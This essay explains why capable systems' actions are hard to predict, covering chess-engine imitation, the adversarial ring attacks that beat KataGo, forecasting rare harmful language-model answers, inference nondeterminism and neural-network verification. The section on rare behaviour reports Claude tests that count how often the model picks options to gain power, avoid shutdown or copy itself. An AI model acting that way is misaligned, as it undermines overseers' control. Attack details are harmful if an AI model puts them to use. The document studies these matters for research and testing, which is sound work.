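The results fit Vinge's principle. The networks that picked Stockfish's move more often also played better, but even the best was 407 Elo points weaker than Stockfish. At that gap, it should score only about 9% of the available points in games against Stockfish, although it picks the same move more than two-thirds of the time. The largest network agreed with Stockfish only about five percentage points more often than the smallest, but was nearly 300 Elo points stronger.

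Some of the moves on which the network differed were decisive. In most of its losses to other engines, a single tactical blunder decided the game. In one game it captured a pawn on h3 with its bishop, and its opponent won the bishop by pushing a pawn to g4. In another it strongly preferred a rook capture and rated Black's position as better, while Stockfish rated White's as better. Chess masters who analysed the game agreed with Stockfish, and by the next move the network also rated White's position as better.

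Other differences hardly mattered. In one winning position, the smallest network could force checkmate in three moves but played a line that took five. The training procedure had counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so training did not favour the shorter one.

Stockfish's choice of move can change with how far ahead it searches. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ran an earlier version at depths of 11 and 15 single moves, it chose the same move at both depths in 69% of positions. The match with the network's 69.4% is a coincidence, since the two tests used different positions. Still, many of the moves the network fails to predict may be ones that Stockfish itself would change with a little more time.

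In a smaller experiment, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to name Stockfish's best move directly. It succeeded in 56.7% of positions, compared with 63.0% for a network of the same size that learned to estimate the value of every move. The gap is partly because the same games provide about 30 times as many value estimates as best moves. But with equal amounts of data, the network trained on best moves was still about 250 Elo points weaker. The researchers suspect that the best move alone provides too little information, because it leaves out how good the alternatives were.

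AlphaZero's network learns to predict AlphaZero's own moves by giving high probabilities to the moves its search will favour. In one tournament, AlphaZero was rated 2502 when it searched with 400 passes per move, and 1620 when it played the network's most probable move without searching.

The claim that the imitating network played at grandmaster level was disputed. Its blitz rating on Lichess was 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. *Skepticism About DeepMind's Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, a post on LessWrong, objected that Lichess ratings run a few hundred points higher than official ones, and that people can play a program there only by seeking it out. One of the researchers replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 at blitz and had lost only two of 365 games against people, and the post's writer accepted this. If the reply is right, the network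 is stronger than almost every human player, even though it fails to predict three in ten of Stockfish's moves.

All these agreement figures come from positions that arose in human games, but Vinge's argument requires a prediction in every position. The imitation may be poorer in unfamiliar positions. The smallest network's rating fell from 2054 to 1539 when it played a variant of chess that shuffles the pieces at the start.

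### Predicting human moves

A chess engine can be much stronger than a player and still fail to predict most of that player's moves. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on how deeply it searched, even though it was far stronger than the people it was matching. Searching less deeply made it weaker but no more like a weak human player. Every version of Stockfish they tested matched strong players more often than weak ones.

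Weak players often miss good moves, so predicting what they will do requires knowing which mistakes people tend to make. The researchers therefore built Maia, a set of nine neural networks similar in design to AlphaZero's. They trained each network on 12 million games between people in a different rating band, with bands ranging from 1100 to 1900, to predict the move the person made next instead of the best move.

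Each Maia network was most accurate for players close to its own rating band, usually one band higher, where it matched between 50.8% and 52.9% of moves. The worst combination, the network for 1900-rated players predicting the moves of 1100-rated players, matched 46%, as many as the best engine matched at any level. Adding a short search lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The networks were most accurate when one move was clearly better than the rest, and less accurate when the person made a bad move.

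Several newer systems have improved on these results. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that covers all skill levels. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes how it works: the network receives the position together with the rating category of each player, and researchers can vary the category while the position and the weights stay the same. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) introduced Allie, which predicts moves from the full record of the game so far. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, then presented Maia-3 and compared it with the others on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games:

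| Predictor | Human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model not designed for chess, predicted people's moves better than Maia and Maia-2. One likely reason is that it had the earlier moves of the game, while those two had only the current position. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 became substantially more accurate when they gave it the previous seven positions as well as the current one, but adding earlier positions made no significant difference. They suggest that people form plans, so their earlier moves help predict their next one.

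*Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves so far and reviews attempts to predict individual players. Adjusting Maia to one player raised the rate at which it matched that player's moves by four or five percentage points, but this took at least 5,000 of the player's games. With about 1,000 games, the original Maia often did better. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduced the requirement to about 20 games by starting from a model of similar players.

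The best model for predicting people's moves is right 57% of the time, while Ruoss and colleagues' network picked Stockfish's move 69% of the time. The tests used different positions and training data, so the exact difference means little. Stockfish plays far better than any person, but there is no sign that this makes it harder for a network to predict. Stockfish applies much the same procedure in every position, whereas two people with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so no single guess can be right for both.

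Yampolskiy suggested, as a rule of thumb, that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the system. Comparisons within one engine roughly fit this rule. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Stockfish at depth 15 chose the same move as Stockfish at depth 11 in 69% of positions, at depth 9 in 63%, at depth 5 in 47% and at depth 1 in 45%. The rule fits much less well between engines of different designs. The strongest version of Leela matched Stockfish at depth 15 in 47% of positions, and the Maia network that imitates 1900-rated players matched it in 46%, although Leela plays far better than those players.

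## Why the result can be easier to predict than the moves

A club player playing Deep Blue will fail to predict many of its moves, but she can be almost certain that it will win. Arbital calls this *Vingean uncertainty*, which means being unsure of a capable agent's actions while being confident of their result. In general, as the engine gets stronger, she will predict fewer of its moves and can be more confident that it will win.

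The result of a game can be easier to predict than its moves, even though the moves determine who wins.

### A player that moves at random

Yudkowsky's thought experiment shows how the result can be easier to predict than the moves. A club player playing Deep Blue gives every legal move a probability before each of its turns. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the probabilities she would give for Deep Blue in the same position. If she gives a recapture 70%, RandomBlue has a 70% chance of recapturing.

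Her forecast of the next move is now the same for both opponents, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. She always leaves some probability on moves that look terrible, in case Deep Blue has seen something she hasn't. If those moves get a total of 2% on each turn, RandomBlue has a 55% chance of playing at least one of them over 40 moves (1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup>). RandomBlue also plays worse than she does, because she always picks the move she thinks best and it picks that move only some of the time.

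The difference is clearest in a position with just two legal moves, one winning and one losing. The club player cannot work out which is which, so she gives each a 50% chance of being played. If Deep Blue can search far enough to tell them apart, she should expect it to win every time, whereas RandomBlue will win half the time.

The rules of chess determine which move wins. A *logically omniscient* person, one who could work out everything that follows from what they know, would put 100% on the winning move. RandomBlue would then always play that move too, and the two opponents would be equally good. The club player can expect different results from them only because she cannot work out all the consequences of the rules. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that Stockfish can't either.

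The same reasoning applies to a whole game. The probability of a sequence of moves is the probability of the first move, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If she could calculate this for every possible game and add up the probabilities of the games that Deep Blue wins, the total would be RandomBlue's chance of beating her. Her move probabilities do not capture the facts that Deep Blue chooses its moves in order to win and that it is much better at chess than she is. She can forecast its result much better by using those two facts.

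### When a move comes as a surprise

Suppose she gave a 1% probability to a move that lets her take the queen. If RandomBlue plays it, she expects to win sooner than she had thought, but if Deep Blue plays it, she expects to lose sooner.

Arbital explains this by what she learns from the move. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest. She had thought a recapture was worth +50 to it and the queen sacrifice −800, but after its search the sacrifice came out ahead. The recapture might be worse than she thought, but then Deep Blue would probably have chosen some other ordinary move. Since the sacrifice beat every alternative, it is probably much better than she thought. When RandomBlue plays the same move, she learns only which move was picked at random, so she has no reason to rate the sacrifice any higher.

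She cannot tell from the move alone which opponent she is facing, because she gave it a 1% chance in both cases. She finds out over the next few moves, when she either wins the queen for nothing or runs into the continuation Deep Blue had calculated. The baffling queen sacrifice is bad news only because Deep Blue is her opponent, and it would be good news if Deep Blue were choosing moves for her.

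A Go match between a strong person and a stronger program shows how this works. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory. They remove a group of the opponent's stones from the board by filling every empty point next to it. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. He had a head start of two stones, worth about 18 points.

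Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. KataGo's second move in the first game was an approach that human players rarely use. Shin said afterwards that the move was perhaps a one-point mistake but had made a month of preparation useless. KataGo took the lead around move 103, and Shin later resigned.

Here the surprise was bad for Shin for a reason that the thought experiment does not include. The move may have been slightly worse than the usual ones, but it led to positions that he had not studied and that KataGo could play better. Such moves do not always work, and the Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that KataGo changed its opening again in the third game, but Shin responded calmly and won.

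### Coins, pinballs and thermostats

A sceptic could say that there is nothing special about this. Nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin, but 1,000 tosses will give between 469 and 531 heads about 95% of the time. A pinball will also end up in the drain at the bottom of the machine, even though nobody can predict how it will bounce on the way.

A forecast of the total number of heads follows from the 50% chance of heads on each coin toss. Similarly, someone who knows how likely a pinball is to bounce each way at each bumper can work out that it will reach the drain. A machine that drew every bounce at random from those probabilities would still send the ball there. But RandomBlue loses when it draws its moves at random from the forecast probabilities of Deep Blue's moves.

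A system with an aim also responds to obstacles differently from one without. A driver who finds a road closed takes another, while a pinball stops against whatever blocks the drain. A chess engine will give up its queen to force checkmate five moves later, but a ball never rolls uphill to reach a deeper valley on the other side.

*Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on Read the Sequences, describes a passenger whose friend drives them to the airport through a city the passenger doesn't know. The passenger can't predict any of the turns but is confident of arriving, and would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of town. They are confident because the friend wants them to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city.

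Knowing that a friend is driving to the airport gives a passenger almost no help in predicting the next left or right. The essay contrasts this with a coin that someone turns over once a minute. If the coin starts heads up, it will show heads after 100 minutes, because 100 is even. The same rule gives the face after 37 minutes, and neither answer requires imagining each step.

Even a device as simple as a thermostat can have a predictable result when its actions are hard to predict. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature next Tuesday but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough, so a change in the weather changes when the heating runs but has little effect on the room's temperature. Similarly, if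 a chess engine's opponent defends differently, the engine plays different moves and usually still wins.

A thermostat can fail, however. If the windows are open in January and the heater is too weak, the room stays cold, although the target temperature has not changed.

### Aim and record

A confident forecast requires evidence of a system's ability as well as knowledge of its aim. *Read the Sequences* imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. A weak player trying to predict either man's next move can only choose the best move they can see, so they make the same guess for both. Knowing that both men want to win doesn't distinguish them either. The reason to bet on Kasparov is his record against other grandmasters.

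AlphaZero had the same objective throughout training, but at first it played almost at random. The objective alone gave no reason to expect it to beat a beginner at that stage.

An engine's record of wins can also mislead someone who doesn't know its objective. Suppose a programmer changes one line of a champion engine so that it plays the move with the lowest score instead of the highest. The engine will then use its skill to get itself checkmated, and its thousands of earlier wins won't help predict its next game. A designer can check for such a change in a hand-written program by reading the code. It is harder to check whether a trained system pursues the objective its designers trained it on.

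Where the aim is known and stable, the Elo scale turns a record into a forecast. If one player's rating is higher than another's by *D* points, the stronger player's expected share of the points is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

For a lead of 400 points, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. For 800 points, it gives 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. So a person rated 800 points below an engine should expect to score about one point in a hundred games.

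A draw counts as half a point, so an expected score of 0.91 does not mean a 91% chance of winning. Over 100 games it could mean 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. Between strong engines, the expected score is much higher than the chance of winning. AlphaZero scored 57% in its 1,000 games against Stockfish, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 52 points, but 839 of those games were draws. A draw was therefore the best prediction for any one game, even for someone certain that AlphaZero was the better player. The result is much easier to predict than the moves only when one side is much stronger.

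The formula also assumes that a single number can describe a player's strength against every opponent. If A is rated 400 points above B, and B 400 above C, then A should score 99% against C, even if the two have never met. This assumption usually works well enough, but it failed badly for KataGo.

### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo learned Go much as AlphaZero did, by playing against itself, and it uses the same kind of search. Go programmers measure the amount of search in *visits*, one for each trip down the search tree. With a few thousand visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than any person in ordinary play. People had used it since 2019 to practise and analyse their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) exposed weaknesses that, as far as anyone knows, none of them had found.

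The researchers trained an attacking program, the *adversary*, by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. They used only the adversary's own moves as training data, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When the adversary searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers let it run the network on any position but not use the weights. They started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

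The first adversary beat KataGo's strongest network in 99.9% of games when that network played without search. In Go a player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Training the adversary took only 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

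They repeated the training against KataGo with this rule in place, and a different adversary emerged. It coaxes KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, and then surrounds and captures the whole ring. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and kept winning when KataGo searched:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
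|---|---|---|
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helped, but nobody could use enough of it to be safe. At 10 million visits, one move takes more than an hour on a good home computer.

The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it easily, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No set of Elo ratings can fit all of these results. Taken at face value, its 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 Elo points above KataGo. The passing adversary was just as weak. In the games recorded in *Human games*, Tony Wang, one of the researchers, beat it by 314.5 points in one game and 253.5 in another.

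KataGo's own forecasts were wrong too. It typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often predicted a loss only one move before the adversary captured the ring. A designer who relied on these estimates would have confidently predicted the wrong result.

People can use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it by studying the adversary's games. Wang and colleagues report that he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would let a professional beat any opponent. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, citing the Financial Times, gives his score as 14 wins in 15 games. He and others used the attack against several other leading Go programs, including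 some whose networks they couldn't access.

KataGo's record accurately reflected its strength against the opponents it had met, all of whom were trying to play good Go. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later research, explained that ring-shaped groups are rare when a program plays itself, so the network gets too few examples to learn how they work. KataGo was playing to win in every game it lost, so people who relied on knowing its aim were right about the aim but wrong to assume that it could beat any opponent.

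### Attempts to fix KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which an opponent was carrying out the ring attack. This worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against an updated network using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the updated networks, and it won 47% of games against that same network at 4,096 visits per move, still using a ring but in a slightly different way.

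Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own approach, which by then had given KataGo much more practice with rings. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. The third was a different type of network. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, which means that it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer had suggested that it might therefore misjudge large groups. The researchers trained a program with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and it reached the level of top professionals.

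New adversaries beat every defence at some level of search:

| Defence | New adversary's method | Defender's visits per move | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice with rings, December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
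| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, same separate adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board* reports that the adversary that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo used 65,536 visits. The separately trained adversary in the arms race had almost no success at 4,096 visits.

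In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and the adversary uses this to save a group that had looked dead. KataGo was trained with that rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

During the arms race, each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it had trained against, and generally all the earlier ones as well. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much. But KataGo did not learn how to handle rings in general. The rings differed in size, position and contents, and people find all of these versions about equally easy to handle. Since a very different type of network had the same weakness, the researchers suspect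 that the cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent that chooses moves the way it does.

Shin's match against KataGo shows that a forecast can also go wrong without a trick of this kind. Shin lost the first game and won the next two. Many experts had said beforehand that one win would be a success, and some analysts thought a person might need a head start of six stones. The Korea Times reports that Shin had studied KataGo for months, and that he won the last game by playing for territory instead of fighting. KataGo's victories in even games were poor evidence of how it would do against a well-prepared champion who started 18 points ahead.

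Three games is also a small sample. If KataGo had a 70% chance of winning each game, Shin would still win at least two of the three about 22% of the time. He said he could not be confident of beating it consistently with the same head start.

### Failures that have not happened yet

Designers often have to judge a system by a record that contains no failures at all. Suppose a system fails at random with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through *n* independent tests without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

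$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run of tests would happen less than 5% of the time. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 3/*n*.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. If 100 million people each used the system once, a failure rate of 0.03% would mean 30,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To bring the limit down to one expected failure in 100 million uses, the designers would need 300 million tests without a failure.

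A system that fails once in a million uses has a 1% chance of failing in 10,000 tests, but it will fail about 100 times in 100 million uses.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the later uses. KataGo could have played any number of ordinary games without meeting the ring attack, and the 3/*n* rule would then have given a very low upper limit on the rate of such losses. Yet KataGo lost nearly every game against an opponent who knew the attack.

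### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Researchers testing a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can sometimes learn more from each test than whether the model failed. A language model normally chooses its words at random, using probabilities it calculates, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer another time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these probabilities to estimate how a model would behave over many more requests than they had tested.

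Their method goes as follows:

1. Collect a set of test requests, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a poison gas.
2. For each request, measure the probability that the model gives the unwanted answer, even if it has never actually done so. For a particular sentence, the researchers can calculate this from the model's word probabilities without generating any answers.
3. Take the ten highest of these probabilities and fit a line that shows how the highest probability grows with the number of requests.
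4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

The line in step 3 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let *p<sub>n</sub>* be the probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*,

$$-\log(-\log p_n) = \alpha + \beta \log n$$

where fitting the line gives α and β. In other words, each time the number of requests grows tenfold, −log *p<sub>n</sub>* shrinks by the same factor.

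Suppose the riskiest request in every 100 has a one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>) chance of getting the harmful answer, and the riskiest in every 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in requests, the chance rises to about 0.2% for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had tested 1,000 requests and seen no harmful answers would then have good reason to expect one after release.

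A harmful answer that is unlikely on any one request can also become likely over many requests. If each of 100,000 requests independently has a one in 100,000 chance of getting the harmful answer, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of them gets it.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tested the method on its Claude models. They had another model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used small samples of the requests to forecast the highest probability in much larger samples. The forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. For a true probability of one in 1,000, that means a forecast between one in 10,000 and one in 100.

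Across all the sample sizes tested, 72% of forecasts were that close. Some of the others missed by a lot, and the average error was a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Underestimating the danger is the worse mistake for a developer, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

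Those tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, but a model could give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller test, the researchers generated at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted how many contained a key ingredient. They used small samples to forecast whether any request would get such an answer more than half the time, and 75% of these forecasts were correct.

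The researchers also tested the method on unwanted choices by the model. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option would give it more power, keep it from being switched off or copy it to another computer. The instructions before each question varied, as they would if different businesses were using the model. Forecasts of the highest probability of the unwanted option were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the sample had pushed that probability above 50%. A model may also behave differently when carrying out a real task than when picking an option on a test.

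The forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the sample, while companies' models answer billions of requests a day. The method also assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may change their requests in response to the model's answers, as the KataGo adversaries did with their moves. They suggest applying the method to live requests after release, so that developers can update their forecasts as people find new ways to use the model.

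## What can be known from the code

Someone who cannot work out an engine's next move can still predict it by running a copy of the engine. If the copy does exactly the same calculation as the original, it produces the same move every time.

Each run gives the engine's move in one position. If a designer wants to know how an engine will handle a new opening in tomorrow's game, one run gives its first reply. The second reply depends on the opponent's next move, so if the opponent has 30 possible moves each turn, covering them all takes 30 more runs. The third reply takes another 900 runs and the fifth another 810,000. At three minutes per run, the fifth reply alone would take more than four and a half years.

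A run also gives a move without a reason. The designer learns that the engine moves its knight in this position, but not whether it would do the same if one pawn stood a square further forward. She can run the copy on that position too, and on as many others as she likes, without finding a rule that covers them all. (Looking for such a rule inside the network is a different kind of work.)

Running a copy of the engine is a good way to find particular failures, as the attacks on KataGo showed, but it cannot rule out failures in untested positions.

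### Why a second run can give a different move

An engine usually plays against a clock, so a copy on a slower or busier computer examines fewer positions and may choose a different move. Parallel search can also change the move, as it could in Deep Blue. Engines keep results from earlier moves in memory, so a copy started mid-game may play differently from one that has played the whole game.

A designer can make a chess engine repeat itself exactly by using one processor, clearing the memory and stopping the search after a fixed number of positions, but the engine will then usually play worse.

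Some systems are designed to choose partly at random. AlphaZero did this during training, and language models normally do it whenever they write. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a setting called the temperature controls how random each choice is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

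In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test with a large open model, Qwen3-235B. The lab sent it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 of them gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

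The differences start with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

The order changes mainly because a server handles requests from many users in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many people assume the cause is that parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main cause. The same multiplication of two large tables of numbers, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics chip, gave identical results down to the last bit.

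Rounding can change the chosen token only when two candidates are almost equally probable. But each token affects all the later ones, so the answers keep diverging after the first difference.

The lab rewrote the relevant parts of the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the lab's improved version and 26 seconds with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, used this work to build a repeatable mode. Designers can therefore make a language model repeatable if they accept slower responses, but someone who uses the model through a company's server has to rely on the company to do so.

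### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Designers would like to answer questions that cannot be settled by a single run, such as whether any position would make a program output an illegal move. Two theorems in computer science show that no general method can answer such questions for every program.

The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no program can solve it for every program and input.

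Suppose someone had such a program, H, which always finishes and always gives the right answer. They could use it to write another program, D, which takes the code of any program P and does the following:

1. It uses H to find out whether P stops when P receives its own code as input.
2. If H's answer is that P stops, D goes into an endless loop.
3. If H's answer is that P runs forever, D stops.

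When D is given its own code, it loops forever if H's answer is that D stops, and it stops if H's answer is that D runs forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, extends this to other properties that depend only on what a program computes, meaning which output it gives for each input and on which inputs it never finishes. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property.

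The proof shows that a method for answering any such question would also solve the halting problem. Suppose that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.) Let A be a program that has the property. For any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that first runs P on x, ignores the result, and then runs A on its own input. If P stops on x, Q computes the same thing as A, so Q has the property. If P never stops on x, Q loops forever on every input, so Q lacks the property. Deciding whether Q has the property would therefore decide whether P stops on x.

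Rice's theorem does not apply to every question about a program. A person can find out whether the code is longer than 1,000 lines by counting them, and whether the program stops within a million steps on a particular input by running it for a million steps.

### An engine that always stops

Both theorems rule out a method that works for every program. They don't settle what people can find out about a particular program, or about a family of programs built in a suitable way. For example, anyone can see that a program whose only instruction is to print the number 1 will stop.

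A chess engine stops because its programmers give it a time limit or a maximum depth, and every position has a finite number of legal moves. If a designer fixes the settings so that runs are repeatable, they could in principle answer any question about the engine's moves by running it in every position.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about neural networks. Most networks perform a fixed series of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so they always finish. An input of *L* bits has 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible values, and trying them all would settle any question about the outputs. For a colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels, *L* is 24,576, and the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits.

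Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) suggested a practical limit of around 2<sup>80</sup> for checks that try every case, in an earlier version of *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Chess has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible positions, or about 2<sup>156</sup>. How an engine behaves in all of them is decidable, but a designer who wants to know needs a method much faster than trying each one.

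### Finite problems that are still too hard

Some finite problems have no fast solution. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved this for chess generalised to *n* × *n* boards, with more of the usual pieces as the board grows. The time any program needs to work out who wins from an arbitrary position grows exponentially with *n*, which is faster than any fixed power such as *n*<sup>100</sup>. Their version omits the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

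The theorem does not apply to the ordinary eight-by-eight board, because a finite table could hold the result of every position on it. It does show that no efficient method exists for chess on boards of any size, so a quick solution to the ordinary game would have to rely on something specific to that board. The theorem also concerns perfect play, whereas an engine plays the best move it can find in a few minutes. Running a copy of the engine predicts that move in a few minutes too, but checking whether the move was right is harder.

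Many neural networks, including AlphaZero's, use *ReLU* units, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. A designer may want to know whether any input within a permitted range leads such a network to a forbidden output. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that this problem is *NP-complete*. A proposed bad input is easy to check by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding one whenever one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

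One of those other problems is 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the task is to decide whether any choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list. A network can represent the puzzle with one input per letter, where 1 means true and 0 means false. One condition might be "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". For this condition, a ReLU unit can compute B − A − C. Its output is 1 if B is true and the other two are false, which is the only way to break the condition, and 0 otherwise. Extra units detect inputs between 0 and 1. Finding an input that leaves all these units at zero is the same as solving the puzzle.

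*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks that Edoardo Manino built in this way to test verification tools. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the organisers know in advance which ones.

### What verification tools can prove

A *verification tool* tries to prove that a statement holds for every input in a range, even if the range contains infinitely many inputs. The most successful tools calculate limits that the output cannot exceed, and divide the problem into parts when those limits are too loose to prove the statement.

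Suppose a designer wants to prove that the output of a tiny network never exceeds 0.6. The network has one input, *x*, between 0 and 1, and two ReLU units. The first unit applies ReLU to *x* − 0.5, the second applies it to 0.5 − *x*, and the network outputs their sum.

1. Each unit can reach at most 0.5, so the sum is at most 1. This limit is too loose to prove the claim.
2. The tool splits the range at *x* = 0.5.
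3. In the lower half the first unit is always zero, so the sum is at most 0.5.
4. In the upper half the second unit is always zero, so the sum is again at most 0.5.

Two short calculations have covered every possible input. Checking every case is difficult because each ReLU unit can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2<sup>300</sup> combinations, about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Good limits let a tool discard huge numbers of cases without examining them, as alpha-beta pruning does in chess.

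The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its main track. They included the following:

| Network | Weights | Problems | What the tools had to prove or disprove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision warnings for aircraft (45 networks) | about 13,000 each | 186 | The advice to turn meets stated safety requirements |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | 1,080 | Every point in a region containing a sentence's rewordings gets the same label |
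| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | Changing each colour value by up to 1/255 leaves the picture's label the same |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | Changing between one pixel and the whole picture slightly leaves the label the same |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems, or about 94%. It proved 1,982 statements and found counterexamples to another 1,182. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

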